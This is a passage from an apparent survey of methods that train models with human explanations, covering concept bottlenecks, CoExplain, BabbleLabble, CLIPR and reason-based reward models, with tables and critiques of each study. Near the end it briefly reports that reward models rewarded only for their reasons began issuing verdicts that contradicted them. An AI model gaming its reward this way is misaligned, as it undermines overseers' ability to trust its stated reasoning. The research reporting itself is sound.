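In the biopsy example, the true grade is always high, so it can't help predict the treatment, while the score determines the treatment completely. The leakage is therefore 1, the maximum. Across eight datasets, the average leakage over a model's concepts correlated with the accuracy lost through correction, with coefficients between 0.49 and 0.84.

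*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses another test, similar to the random-region control for image explanations. It shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The shuffled labels contain no information about the images or verdicts, so a model that still gives accurate verdicts must be getting its information some other way.

A low leakage score can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports almost no leakage for one design, but only because that design predicts the verdict from the image and not from its concepts.

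### Incomplete lists and the cost of repairs

The simplest fix is to round each score to yes or no before it reaches the verdict predictor. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared models with these binary concepts against models with graded ones. The binary models leaked almost nothing. The table shows how much accuracy they lost.

| Dataset | Binary concepts | Graded concepts | Unrestricted network |
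|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Pascal-Part | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |
| PartImageNet | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |

PartImageNet has only 40 concepts, all object parts, for 158 classes. A classifier given the true concepts picks the right class about 12% of the time. Most of the graded models' accuracy at predicting the class must therefore have come from something other than whether each part was present, even though the models looked successful because they predicted the concepts with 98% to 99% accuracy.

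Even without leakage, the concept predictor may not detect a concept as an expert would. Alshami and colleagues tested bird models on synthetic images with one attribute swapped for another. The models recognised the new attribute in only 28% to 34% of cases, which is worse than chance. The models seem to have memorised the attributes of each species. This is easy to do with Koh and colleagues' training labels, which give every bird of a species the same attributes. A network can recognise a crow first and then report black wings, although the bottleneck is supposed to make it identify the species from the attributes.

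Other repairs keep the graded scores. Parisini and colleagues found that raising $\lambda$ reduces leakage but never eliminates it, and that values above about 10 can prevent the model from learning the verdicts properly. Mahinpei and colleagues added a spare unit for the missing concept, but it did not reliably learn that concept, and the other scores still leaked. Forcing the concept scores to be uncorrelated did not stop the leakage either, because uncorrelated scores can still contain information about each other. A direct connection from the input to the verdict recovers accuracy, but Koh and colleagues point out that correcting a concept then has an uncertain effect, because the connection may carry information about the same concept.

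The remaining option is to improve the list of concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest treating a large gap between graded and binary scores as a sign that experts should add or refine concepts. This deals with the cause, but someone has to label each new concept throughout the training data.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that concept lists are normally incomplete and that some leakage is therefore useful. On this view, leakage is benign if the model remains accurate and still responds properly to corrections. Developers can encourage this by also training the model to give the right verdict when every concept has its true value. If the list lacks something the verdict depends on, a model without leakage can't fully explain the verdict either. This is a reasonable defence of leaky models as tools that experts can correct,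 but they still don't decide on the expert's grounds, because part of each verdict depends on information that nobody has named. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leakage may make it easier for a model to learn shortcuts, but regards this as a general problem with neural networks.

### Predicting the reason beside the verdict

TED, short for Teaching Explanations for Decisions, drops the bottleneck and treats the expert's reason as a second label. *Teaching Meaningful Explanations* (Codella, Hind and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with noughts and crosses, where each position has a preferred move and one of four reasons for it: win, block, threat or empty square. TED can combine each move with its reason, which turns nine labels into 36 that any classifier can learn. It can also train a network with separate outputs for the label and the reason, or find similar training cases and copy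 their labels and reasons.

In a test on about 10,000 photographs, the labels were beauty ratings and the reasons were 11 attributes that photographers consider. An ordinary network placed 41% of the photographs in the correct third of the ratings. A network with two outputs placed 47% correctly, and copying from similar cases placed 53% correctly. But copying still reached 51% when the researchers trained the measure of similarity on the ratings alone, so the reasons contributed little of its gain over the ordinary network.

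A network with separate outputs for the verdict and the reason doesn't compute the verdict from the reason. The outputs share a set of internal features, but each can use different ones. In the knee example, such a network could estimate bone spurs from the bone and severity from a hospital tag in the corner of the image. If the radiologist set the spur score to 0, the severity would stay at 1.9. Merging the verdict and reason into one label doesn't help, because it ensures only that they form a permitted pair. The network can still use any features to choose that pair.

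Learning to predict the reasons may still improve the model's internal features. In Koh and colleagues' bird experiment, the unrestricted network that also predicted the concepts had the lowest error. Codella and colleagues want explanations that users will understand and can check against the case, and they don't claim to constrain the model's reasoning.

JOEL, a system for fraud analysts, is closer to a concept bottleneck. In *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge*, Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) placed a layer of concepts such as "suspicious email" before the layer that makes the decision. They had 9.3 million online payments but no concept labels, so they linked the company's existing fraud rules to the concepts and used the rules to label the payments. They trained 71 versions of this design and 71 versions of another that predicted the concepts and the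 decision in parallel. When each flagged 3% of legitimate payments, the best version of JOEL caught 22.8% of frauds and the best parallel version caught 20.0%.

Three analysts then reviewed 1,561 payments and selected the concepts behind each decision. Training on 1,000 of these reviews raised the mean AUC for predicting concepts in the rest from 0.539 to 0.613. Nearly half of the gain came from one concept, "suspicious items", whose AUC rose from 0.29 to 0.71. The AUC fell for four of the twelve concepts, and four ended below 0.5, the score for random guessing. Balayan and colleagues suggest that the analysts may have understood some concepts differently. The analysts were also only 60% to 64% accurate in a preliminary test.

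The gain measures how well JOEL predicts the analysts' reasons, not how well it detects fraud or how much it relies on those reasons. JOEL trains both layers together on graded scores, which allows leakage. Balayan and colleagues acknowledge that the network does not have to use the concepts' meaning.

Dix and colleagues propose a method that needs neither a complete list of concepts nor a label for every case. The developer assigns a concept, such as irregular rhythm, to one node in a narrow layer of a network. When an expert has supplied the concept's value for a training case, the program passes that value forward in place of the node's own output. It also uses the difference between the two as an error signal to train the earlier layers to detect the concept. The network trains as usual on cases without a value.

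This gives the later layers the true concept, as independent training does. But the other nodes in the layer are unconstrained, so the network can reach its verdict without using the concept. Dix and colleagues have not tested the idea. An obvious first experiment would be to correct the node in new cases and check whether the verdict changes.

### Concepts from foundation models

Labelling 112 attributes in thousands of photographs is expensive, so many developers now use foundation models, which are large models trained on broad collections of data. A language model proposes the concepts, and a second model, trained on images and text, labels the photographs with them. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) tested the labelling by giving such models the concept lists that people had already used.

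The results depended heavily on the images. For birds, a model called Grounding DINO found 90% of the attributes present, and 97% of those it reported were correct. For celebrities' faces, the best model found 67% of the attributes present, and 69% of those it reported were correct. For computer-generated shapes, no model got more than about a third of its reported attributes right. The models were small by current standards, and larger ones may do much better.

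The table compares a bottleneck trained on human concept labels with one trained on scores from CLIP, a model that measures how well a caption fits an image. F1 measures the quality of the verdicts, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Dataset | Verdict F1, human labels | Verdict F1, CLIP | Concept AUC, human labels | Concept AUC, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| Faces | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
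| Birds | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.25 |

The verdicts were about equally good, but CLIP's version did not learn the concepts that people meant, so the expert's words would mean something else in its explanations. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, a bottleneck of the same type leaked strongly.

Letting a language model choose the concepts makes such problems harder to see, because there are no expert labels to compare with. Some of the concepts it proposes are irrelevant or not visible. Earlier studies had reported higher accuracy on the birds using lists of up to ten thousand concepts, but Debole and colleagues suspect that lists of this size carry information about the verdict even when the concepts mean nothing. In five models that work without human concept labels, Alshami and colleagues found that the image regions the models linked to a given concept often had little in common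 across pictures, especially for small parts of objects.

Debole and colleagues suggest asking people to label only the concepts that the foundation model labels badly. This could save most of the work, but finding those concepts requires at least a small sample of expert labels for every concept.

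## CoExplain: turning a user's decision tree into a neural network

A decision tree is the fullest explanation a user can give, because it specifies which features matter, where the thresholds are and how the conditions combine. A user could run a complete tree as a program, but handwritten rules are often inaccurate, as the chess players found when they tried to define a bad bishop. If a program converts the tree into a neural network, ordinary training can improve it.

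Researchers were already building rules into neural networks in the 1990s. The survey *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (2022) lists KBANN among the first systems to build them into a network's structure. *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) describes how KBANN gives each conclusion in a set of if-then rules its own unit, with large weights on the rule's conditions and weights near zero on other links. The network starts out giving the same answers as the rules, and training on labelled examples then adjusts the weights. One test was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that precede genes. Rules taken from the biological literature recognised none of the 53 promoters among 106 sequences, but a network built from those rules needed only about 15 training examples to come within five percentage points of the error rate it reached with 80,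 while an ordinary network needed more than 50. On a second DNA problem, starting from rules lowered the error rate by about 20 points when examples were scarce but raised it by two points on the largest training set. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik also turned trained networks back into rules, which classified new sequences at least as well as the networks did.

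*Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents CoExplain, a program that lets people with no technical training translate a decision tree into a neural network and back. It displays the rules as a flowchart. Users can read a tree that describes the network, write their own tree, or ask the program to enhance what they have written.

### From a network to a tree and back

CoExplain produces a readable tree by training it on the network's predictions instead of the correct labels, a technique called distillation. The tree approximates the network, and in the main study the two agreed in about 97% of cases. The study limited trees to four levels and 16 leaves so that participants could follow them.

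Writing goes the other way. Suppose a user writes: if $x_1$ is at least 5, then class I; otherwise, if $x_2$ is at least 8, then class I; otherwise class II. CoExplain builds a network with three layers:

1. *Tests.* Each test gets two neurons, one for "yes" and one for "no". The neurons for the first test compute $x_1 - 5$ and $5 - x_1$, so the threshold becomes a bias in the network.
2. *Paths.* Each route through the tree gets one neuron. If a route requires two answers with values $p$ and $q$, the neuron computes $\max(0, p + q - 1)$, which is 1 only if both answers are 1.
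3. *Classes.* Each class gets one neuron, which adds up the routes that lead to it and cuts off the total at 1.

If every test returned exactly 0 or 1, this network would always give the same output as the tree. But training by gradient descent requires outputs that change gradually, so CoExplain passes each test through the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. The table shows how the network processes the point $(4, 9)$.

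| Part of the tree | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ is at least 5 | $\sigma(4 - 5)$ | 0.27 |
| $x_1$ is below 5 | $\sigma(5 - 4)$ | 0.73 |
| $x_2$ is at least 8 | $\sigma(9 - 8)$ | 0.73 |
| $x_2$ is below 8 | $\sigma(8 - 9)$ | 0.27 |
| First route to class I | Value of "$x_1$ is at least 5" | 0.27 |
| Second route to class I | $\max(0,\ 0.73 + 0.73 - 1)$ | 0.46 |
| Route to class II | $\max(0,\ 0.73 + 0.27 - 1)$ | 0 |
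| Class I score | $\min(1,\ 0.27 + 0.46)$ | 0.73 |
| Class II score | Value of its only route | 0 |

The network chooses class I, as the tree does. Chen and colleagues describe the conversion as exact, but with the sigmoid the network can disagree with the tree near a threshold. At $(4.5, 7.5)$ both tests fail, so the tree chooses class II, but the network gives class I a score of 0.38 and class II a score of 0.24. Larger weights would prevent this by making each test switch more sharply. With weights of 4, which Towell and Shavlik found worked well in their networks, the scores would be 0.12 and 0.76. How much this matters depends on the units. An error within half a unit of a threshold is trivial for a house's floor area in square feet, but not for its number of bedrooms.

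CoExplain also adds spare neurons with weights of zero, which have no effect until training changes them. They let the network learn branches that the user did not write. KBANN lacked this ability because, as *Connectionist Theory Refinement* explains, training could alter the conditions of its existing rules but could not create new ones.

### Enhancing a tree without taking it over

The design of the enhancements came from an earlier study, in which 14 university students wrote rules for predicting income, house prices and heart disease. The students could see a guideline rule for each task and the accuracy of their own rules. The guideline rules were more accurate, but most students preferred rules that made sense to them. One said that "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic". Another kept to the guideline for house prices, but only because she agreed with the reasoning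 behind it.

The students had views about which features mattered and in what order, but they often had to guess at cut-offs, and one wanted to be told a normal resting blood pressure. (Argument-based learning also leaves cut-offs to the program.) Some students also knew that their trees were incomplete but didn't know where to extend them.

CoExplain therefore offers two kinds of enhancement. The conservative kind retrains only the thresholds. In the example, training might change the bias from −5 to −4.5, and the rule would become "$x_1$ is at least 4.5". Users can lock a threshold they are sure of. The more radical kind retrains the whole network, including the spare neurons, and distils a new tree from it. The new tree may have different features in a different order. The program shows its version beside the user's, and the user can accept all or part of it.

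To stop the new tree from drifting too far, training minimises a loss with three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{data}}(\hat y, y) + \lambda_b\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{behaviour}}(\tilde y, \tilde y') + \lambda_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{structure}}(\hat d, d).$$

- *Data.* The first term compares the network's predictions $\hat y$ with the correct labels $y$.
- *Behaviour.* The second compares the predictions of the newly distilled tree, $\tilde y$, with those of the user's tree, $\tilde y'$.
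- *Structure.* The third concerns $d$, the tree edit distance between the two trees. Counting edits gives no gradient to train on, so a second model learns to estimate the distance from the network's weights. Its estimate is $\hat d$.

Users set $\lambda_b$ and $\lambda_t$ with two sliders, labelled as similarity of predictions and of structure. A tree can be similar to the user's in one way but not the other. If the example tree tested $x_2$ first and $x_1$ second, it would classify every case as before but have a different structure, so a user who cares about the order of the reasoning needs the structure slider. A user who cares about the predictions needs the other slider, because raising the threshold for $x_1$ from 5 to 50 is a single edit that could change many of them.

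Chen and colleagues define the structure term as the squared difference between the estimated and measured distances. Minimising this term makes the estimate more accurate, but does not by itself make the distance small. To keep the new tree close to the user's, training would also have to reduce the estimated distance, which the published formula omits.

Both enhancements start from the user's tree and may change it to fit the data. Locking a threshold keeps that one test the same, but retraining the rest of the network can still change how much the test matters. Towell and Shavlik considered a similar safeguard, a penalty on weights that moved away from their initial values, but did not use it in their 1994 experiments.

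### The study with 43 participants

Chen and colleagues compared three versions of the program. Fifteen participants could only read the tree distilled from a trained network, 14 edited rules by hand, and 14 used CoExplain with its enhancements. All three groups worked on the three tasks from the earlier study.

The experimenters deliberately based the model and the participants' background knowledge on different data. They split each dataset in two, by sex for income and heart disease and at a building age of 50 years for house prices. They trained the model on one part and used the other to produce a guideline tree, which participants studied before they began. A participant who followed the guideline would therefore disagree with the model, much as an expert might disagree with a model trained on a different population.

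| Measure | Read-only | Manual editing | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the model's original data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy on the guideline data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Tree edit distance from the guideline | 13.74 | 3.13 | 6.64 |
| Editing time per task | – | 7.18 minutes | 3.36 minutes |

Editing moved the model towards the guideline but made it less accurate on the original data. With CoExplain, this accuracy fell about half as much as with manual editing, and editing took less than half the time. Measured by tree edit distance, CoExplain's trees were further from the guideline than the hand-edited ones, but they were slightly more accurate on the guideline data. This is possible because tree edit distance counts changes regardless of how many cases they affect.

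The evidence on guideline accuracy is weaker than it appears from the averages, because the interface had no significant main effect on it and the differences between interfaces varied strongly from task to task. The interface did significantly affect original accuracy, tree edit distance and editing time.

Whether the edits improved the model depends on where someone would use it. Chen and colleagues liken the guideline to textbook knowledge that does not transfer directly to practice, and the original data to practice itself. By that comparison, participants made the model less accurate on the data that represents practice, by 19 percentage points when they edited by hand and by nine when they used CoExplain. If the model were used on the population behind the guideline, the same edits would be a large improvement. The study can't distinguish a user who corrects a model from one who makes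 it worse, because the experimenters chose which data to call the guideline.

Participants also tried to predict the model's answers, first without the tree and then with it. On house prices, with the tree visible, those who could only read it were right 61.9% of the time, compared with 89.6% for those who edited it manually and 87.6% for those who used CoExplain. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the generation effect, the finding that people remember material better if they produced it themselves. But the groups were predicting different models. The editing groups had changed theirs to resemble a guideline they already knew, while the read-only group's model contradicted it. A fairer test would give the edited trees to people who had not worked on them. Even so, the read-only group could have answered correctly in nearly every case by following the displayed tree. Many of them seem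 to have relied on their own expectations instead.

Participants accepted about 90% of CoExplain's edits. Some objected, including one who complained that it had removed bedrooms and bathrooms from the house-price tree. Another kept adding the age of the house, which CoExplain kept dropping, and concluded, "maybe I should just follow the AI". Deferring may have been sensible, but it means that users may agree with a final tree that isn't close to their original reasons.

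Chen and colleagues also estimated how many new labels the model would need to match CoExplain's performance on the guideline. On heart disease, it needed 148, or about 16 minutes of work at 6.6 seconds per label. This overstates the saving, because the labels in the simulation came from the guideline tree, and anyone who has that tree can use it to label all 460 cases automatically. The comparison would be more useful for an expert who hasn't written down their rules, but then the time needed to work out the rules should count too.

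All the participants came from one university, most were students in their early twenties, and each task used only four or five features. The experimenters supplied the guidelines, so the results don't show whether people's trees describe how they would really decide. The comparison between groups is also in some doubt, because the manual-editing group appears to be the same 14 students as in the earlier study. Both groups have the labels E1 to E14, and Chen and colleagues analyse the earlier group's predictions in the main evaluation. If they are the same students, they took part before the design of CoExplain was complete, and random assignment can't have covered all three groups.

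In a separate demonstration with richer medical rules, Chen and colleagues took nine decision trees from a textbook on reading heart traces, used existing software to extract measurements such as heart rate and wave durations, and trained a network for each tree. The combined system reached 92% accuracy and an AUC of 0.84 over 21 diagnoses. The accuracy figure is hard to interpret because most patients lack most diagnoses. Chen and colleagues did not compare the system with networks trained without the rules. No cardiologist edited the trees, so the demonstration does not show how experts would use the program.

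### Rules laid over an unchanged model

CoExplain has to retrain a network each time it enhances a tree. Daly, Mattetti and colleagues (2021), in *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations*, leave the model unchanged and change how other software uses it. They designed their method for organisations whose policies change faster than they can collect new labels.

Suppose a bank has approved loans for applicants over 30 with an income above 50,000 and a master's degree, and then lowers the age limit to 26. A model trained on past decisions will keep rejecting people of 28. In Daly and colleagues' system, the user sees a rule that approximates the model's reasoning and changes "age over 30" to "age over 26". The program stores both versions. When an applicant of 28 meets the new rule but not the old one, the program changes the age to 31 and runs the model again. If the model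 approves the applicant at 31, the bank approves the loan. If the model still rejects the applicant, the reason was probably something other than age, such as a large debt.

This is the soft version of the constraint, where the model's prediction is final. In the hard version, the program returns the verdict in the user's rule even if the model predicts something else, which suits legal requirements that allow no exceptions.

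Daly and colleagues tested both on four public datasets with a simulated user. The soft version usually improved accuracy between retrainings of the model, and usually did better than the hard version. The exception was noughts and crosses, where simple rules completely determine the result. When the underlying model had trained on only 2% of the data, the soft version soon fell behind a model that kept learning from new labels, while the hard version outperformed it. The simulated user's corrections came from rules fitted to the whole dataset, including the test cases, so these results overstate how well the rules would work with a real user, who would not have that information.

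The overlay takes effect immediately and works with any model, but it doesn't change the model's own reasoning. If the bank's model relied on a confound, such as the branch where people applied, it would continue to do so for every applicant. The overlay also depends on the displayed rule describing the model well. If the model's real cut-off were 33, changing an applicant's age to 31 would have no effect, and the soft version would wrongly rule out age as the obstacle. Daly and colleagues also assume that no two rules conflict, which someone would have to check as the list of rules grew.

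### Constraining a feature's average effect

Some experts can't write a tree but know the general shape of a relationship. Engineers know that concrete gains strength quickly at first and then more slowly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its age. By that rule, it gains as much strength between days 7 and 14 as between days 14 and 28. *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence* (Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu, 2026) turns such knowledge into a penalty during training.

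The partial dependence of a model on a feature is the average prediction when that feature has a given value. To calculate it for concrete aged 28 days, the program takes every mixture in the training data, sets its age to 28, leaves its other ingredients alone and averages the model's predictions. For a model $h$ and a value $v$ of the feature,

$$\mathrm{PD}(h, v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h\big(v,\ x^{(i)}_{\text{other}}\big),$$

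where $x^{(i)}_{\text{other}}$ stands for the other features of case $i$. The expert supplies a curve, here $f(v) = \phi_0 \ln v + \phi_1$, without having to know the two constants. Training minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h(x^{(i)}) - y^{(i)}\big)^2 + \lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big(\mathrm{PD}(h, v_j) - f(v_j)\big)^2$$

and periodically refits the constants to the network's current average curve. The $M$ values $v_j$ need not occur in the data, so the expert can constrain the model at ages that nobody has measured.

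The constraint reduced the network's errors when there were only 25 or 50 samples of concrete for training, but made little difference with 100. Claes and colleagues then trained networks only on concrete up to 15 days old and tested them on older samples. Both the unconstrained networks and those constrained only at the ages in the training data did badly. Networks constrained at evenly spaced ages across the whole range did almost as well as if they had trained on samples of every age.

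The curve need not be exactly right for this to work. Claes and colleagues replaced the logarithm with a square root, which also rises ever more slowly but has the wrong shape. When the training data covered all ages, the constraint no longer helped. When there were no data beyond 15 days, the square root was nearly as good as the logarithm in that range, since a roughly correct curve is much better than none. This agrees with the theory of bias and variance under constraints, according to which an imperfect explanation is most useful when labels are scarce.

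The method does not control how a feature affects individual cases. Suppose a doctor states that asthma raises the risk of death from pneumonia by two percentage points on average. A network could match this average by raising the risk by ten points for half of the patients and lowering it by six for the other half, so it would still treat asthma as protective for many of the people the doctor was worried about. Claes and colleagues acknowledge that averages can hide opposite effects, and suggest constraining the curve for each case instead, which they have not yet tried. The averages can also include impossible cases, because the program changes one feature while holding related ones fixed. The penalty is slow to compute on large datasets because each point on the curve requires a prediction for every training case, although the program can save time by using a random sample.

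## Free-text reasons: from labelling functions to language models

Annotators can give reasons in writing that they can't give by marking the data. For example, they can't highlight a word that is missing from a text, but they can write that two people are probably not married because the words "husband" and "wife" do not occur. It is difficult to turn such a sentence into something a learning algorithm can use. Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues (2018), in *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*, did this with BabbleLabble, which translates each explanation into small programs that label other examples.

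### From one sentence to thousands of labels

One of their tasks was to decide whether a news sentence suggests that two named people are married. Suppose the sentence is "Peter Hall and his wife Anna Reid left early", and an annotator labels the pair as married because "his wife" is right before person 2. BabbleLabble handles this explanation in four steps:

1. *Parse.* A hand-written grammar with 200 rule templates produces every program that the explanation could describe. "Right before" should mean immediately before, but the parser also produces a version in which "his wife" stands to the right of person 2. Each version is a labelling function, which answers yes or no for a pair of names, or abstains.
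2. *Filter.* BabbleLabble runs each function on the annotator's own example. "His wife" stands to the left of Anna Reid, so the second version fails to give the annotator's label and the program discards it. It also discards functions that duplicate another or label every example the same way, and keeps only the most specific function left from each explanation.
3. *Vote.* The remaining functions label 22,195 pairs of names that nobody has labelled.
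4. *Train.* A logistic regression learns from the combined votes.

The functions often disagree, so BabbleLabble weights their votes, giving less weight to functions that often conflict with the others. It doesn't need any correct labels to do this. The probability of a yes is $\sigma(Y - N)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $Y$ is the total weight of the functions that vote yes and $N$ is the total weight of those that vote no. If the "his wife" function votes yes with a weight of 2 and another function votes no with a weight of 0.5, the probability is $\sigma(1.5)$, or 0.82.

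The table compares 30 explanations with various numbers of ordinary labels. The other two tasks were to find chemicals that cause diseases and enzymes that act on proteins. Scores are F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Task | 30 explanations | 30 labels | 150 labels | 300 labels | 1,000 labels | 3,000 labels | 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spouses | 50.1 | 15.5 | 16.4 | 17.2 | 22.8 | 41.8 | 55.0 |
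| Diseases | 42.3 | 32.1 | 34.4 | 37.5 | 41.9 | 44.5 | – |
| Proteins | 47.3 | 39.3 | 46.8 | 51.0 | 57.6 | – | – |

Hancock and colleagues say this trains classifiers 5 to 100 times faster, but those figures compare the number of explanations with the number of labels, not the time taken. Thirty explanations took as long to collect as 60 labels, so using explanations reduced collection time more than 50-fold for spouses and 2.5- to 5-fold for proteins. For diseases, someone translated existing Python functions into sentences, so the result is little evidence of how much time an annotator would save. Both methods also needed between 773 and 2,796 labelled examples to choose the training settings.

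The filters mattered more than the quality of the parser. Without them, the average F1 fell from 46.6 to 31.2, while a perfect parser would have raised it only to 46.8. Some explanations made poor rules even when parsed correctly, because BabbleLabble applies a reason given for one sentence to thousands of others. One explanation said that a couple were married because "husband" occurred right before person 1. The rule correctly parsed from it was right 13.6% of the time, and changing "person 1" to "person 2" raised this to 66.2%.

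The final classifier also does not have to rely on the annotators' reasons. On the disease task, it relied heavily on phrases such as "could produce a", whose words appeared in none of the explanations. Being able to use other features raised the average F1 by 4.3 points over using the weighted votes directly, but the explanations therefore supplied labels without constraining how the classifier reached its answers.

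### Rules from ordinary conversation

BabbleLabble's parser could parse "X comes before Y" but not "the order of appearance is X, Y". *Teach me how to Label* (2021) replaced the hand-written grammar with a trained language model, so that annotators could phrase their rules more loosely. Today's large language models can pick out a rule from a conversation and apply it as written, without translating it into a labelling function. The rule can even use a word like "healthy" that matches no column in the data, whereas a concept bottleneck would first need labelled examples of "healthy".

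Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, use this ability in CLIPR, a program for requests that have several acceptable answers, such as "get me something to drink with my sandwich". It works as follows:

1. *Ask.* A language model reads some sample requests and their possible answers, without knowing which answers the user prefers. It looks for ways in which the answers differ, such as temperature or sweetness, and asks the user about them.
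2. *Write rules.* The model condenses the conversation into a numbered list, with entries such as "Always serve drinks cold".
3. *Watch for a drop in accuracy.* The user accepts or corrects each decision. The program considers asking another question if accuracy on the latest batch is more than $\alpha$ standard deviations below the average.
4. *Test the revision.* The program adopts new rules only if they are at least as accurate as the old ones on the cases it has handled since the last revision.

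The experiments mostly set $\alpha$ to 1.5. If accuracy on five batches is 90%, 80%, 90%, 80% and 50%, the average is 78% and the standard deviation is about 15 points. The last batch is 28 points below average, more than the threshold of 22, so the program may ask. It may also ask after the first batch, because rules that are wrong from the start might never cause a drop.

Condensing a conversation into a rule can change what the user said. In one published excerpt, a participant asked to avoid caffeine after 2 pm, and the rule became "Avoid caffeinated drinks after lunch; morning is fine". With CLIPR, the user can at least read the rule and object to it. In a study with 30 participants, 29 agreed that the rules represented their preferences.

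CLIPR chose the participant's preferred option in 84% of kitchen requests similar to the samples. GATE, which holds a similar conversation but gives the model the raw transcript, did so in 70%. On less familiar requests, CLIPR scored 87% and GATE 85%, which is not a significant difference. CLIPR could also ask further questions after mistakes, so its advantage may not come from the written rules alone.

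To test the check on revisions, Hyk and Saisubramanian had a simulated user give answers that contradicted its real preferences. CLIPR rejected 25 of the 33 revisions that followed and accepted the other eight. Accuracy was between 2 and 11 percentage points higher than without the check. The check also drops old cases after each accepted revision, so a later rule could undo something the program had learned.

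### Explaining what counts as respectful

Conversation can also supply an agent's training reward, the score for how well it behaves. In Blair, Larson and Law's *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), 21 participants watched a simulated farmer move around four orchards, picking apples and collecting rubbish, and explained in a few sentences whether it was acting respectfully. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, guessed which features each participant was using and suggested others, such as whether the farmer took a neighbour's apples. The model then judged new episodes with the whole conversation in its prompt.

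Nine other participants did the same for dilemmas in which a self-driving car must choose whom to hit. Every participant also labelled 50 cases. Blair and colleagues trained small neural networks on 30 of these and tested all the methods on the other 20. The table gives balanced accuracy for the respect task and ordinary accuracy for the car dilemmas.

| Source of the model's judgements | Respect | Self-driving car |
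|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 68% | 65% |
| First explanations only | 59% | 53% |
| The participant's own 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| Everyone's labels combined | 48% | 77% |

The conversational method did best on the respect task. Participants used 12 different features to judge the farmer, and only one pair used the same set, which helps explain why combining their labels was no better than guessing. On the car dilemmas, labels beat conversation by 14 percentage points in the reported accuracies, which contradicts a figure caption in the paper stating that the conversational method consistently outperformed the others on this task.

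The conversations used only four to six explained examples per person, but they didn't save time. The average conversation about respect took 16 minutes, while labelling 30 cases took about eight minutes at the participants' average speed. Many participants also changed their definition of respect during the conversation, partly because of the model's suggestions. They labelled the test cases afterwards, so the first explanations may have scored badly because they described views that the participants no longer held.

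### Adding reasons to preferences

Developers often train language models and robots on preferences. An annotator sees two answers, or two paths taken by a robot, and picks the better one. A reward model learns to score the preferred one higher, and the language model or robot then trains to get high scores. If the reward model scores the options $R_A$ and $R_B$, the usual formula for the probability that people prefer A is $\sigma(R_A - R_B)$. As with labels, many scoring rules can fit the same choices. Dix and colleagues suggest also asking annotators why they prefer an answer, but leave open how a model should learn from the reply.

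The simplest way is to train the reward model to predict the reason as well. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 350 comparisons of a simulated robot's paths, with tags such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path" explaining each choice. They added a loss for predicting the wrong tags. They also tried regularisation, a penalty that keeps the rewards small and smooth and doesn't use the tags. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot reached its goal without a collision, and how often three annotators preferred its path in blind comparisons. The learned reward had a weight of 0.1 or 0.2 relative to the ordinary reward for completing the task.

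| Reward model trained on | Success, 0.1 | Success, 0.2 | Preferred, 0.1 | Preferred, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 67% | 65% | 33% | 23% |
| Preferences and reasons | 73% | 68% | 65% | 67% |
| Preferences, regularised | 75% | 82% | 68% | 82% |
| Preferences and reasons, regularised | 78% | 73% | 67% | 80% |

Adding reasons to preferences helped, but regularisation helped at least as much. Once regularisation was used, adding reasons made little difference to the annotators' choices and had mixed effects on success. This resembles the random-region control for image models, where the benefit came from the extra loss rather than from what people had marked. As with TED, the model can predict the reward without relying on the predicted reason.

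Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, used reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. They took written explanations from human annotators, had GPT-5 split them into separate points, and used another language model to match these points with the reward model's reasons. The training signal is

$$\text{verdict} \times \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} m_k P_k,$$

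where the verdict is 1 if correct and 0 otherwise, and $n$ is the number of points the annotator made. For the $k$th reason on the model's list, $m_k$ is 1 if it matches one of those points, and $P_k$ is the share of the first $k$ reasons that match. Suppose the annotator made four points and the model's first and third reasons match. The sum is $1 + \tfrac{2}{3}$, so a correct verdict earns 0.42. Moving the second match up the list raises this to 0.5. A wrong verdict earns nothing, however good the reasons.

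Compared with rewarding correct verdicts alone, rewarding both verdicts and reasons raised the larger model's accuracy from 84.9% to 87.1% on one public test of reward models and from 75.7% to 82.0% on another. Training on verdicts alone reduced the overlap between the model's reasons and the annotators' points from 25% to 21%, while training on both raised it to 37%. Rewarding only the reasons failed because the models began to give verdicts that contradicted their reasons.

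These are among the strongest results for written reasons, but some of the gain could come from more detailed feedback of any kind, because the combined signal is graded while a verdict is only right or wrong. Training with reasons taken from other examples would help separate this effect from that of the reasons' content, but the comparison doesn't include this control.

How a model learns from reasons also matters outside preference training. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) found that only some methods of training with reasons did better than training on labels alone. The most reliable method balanced learning the reasons with learning the labels directly.

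### Naming the feature a demonstration left out

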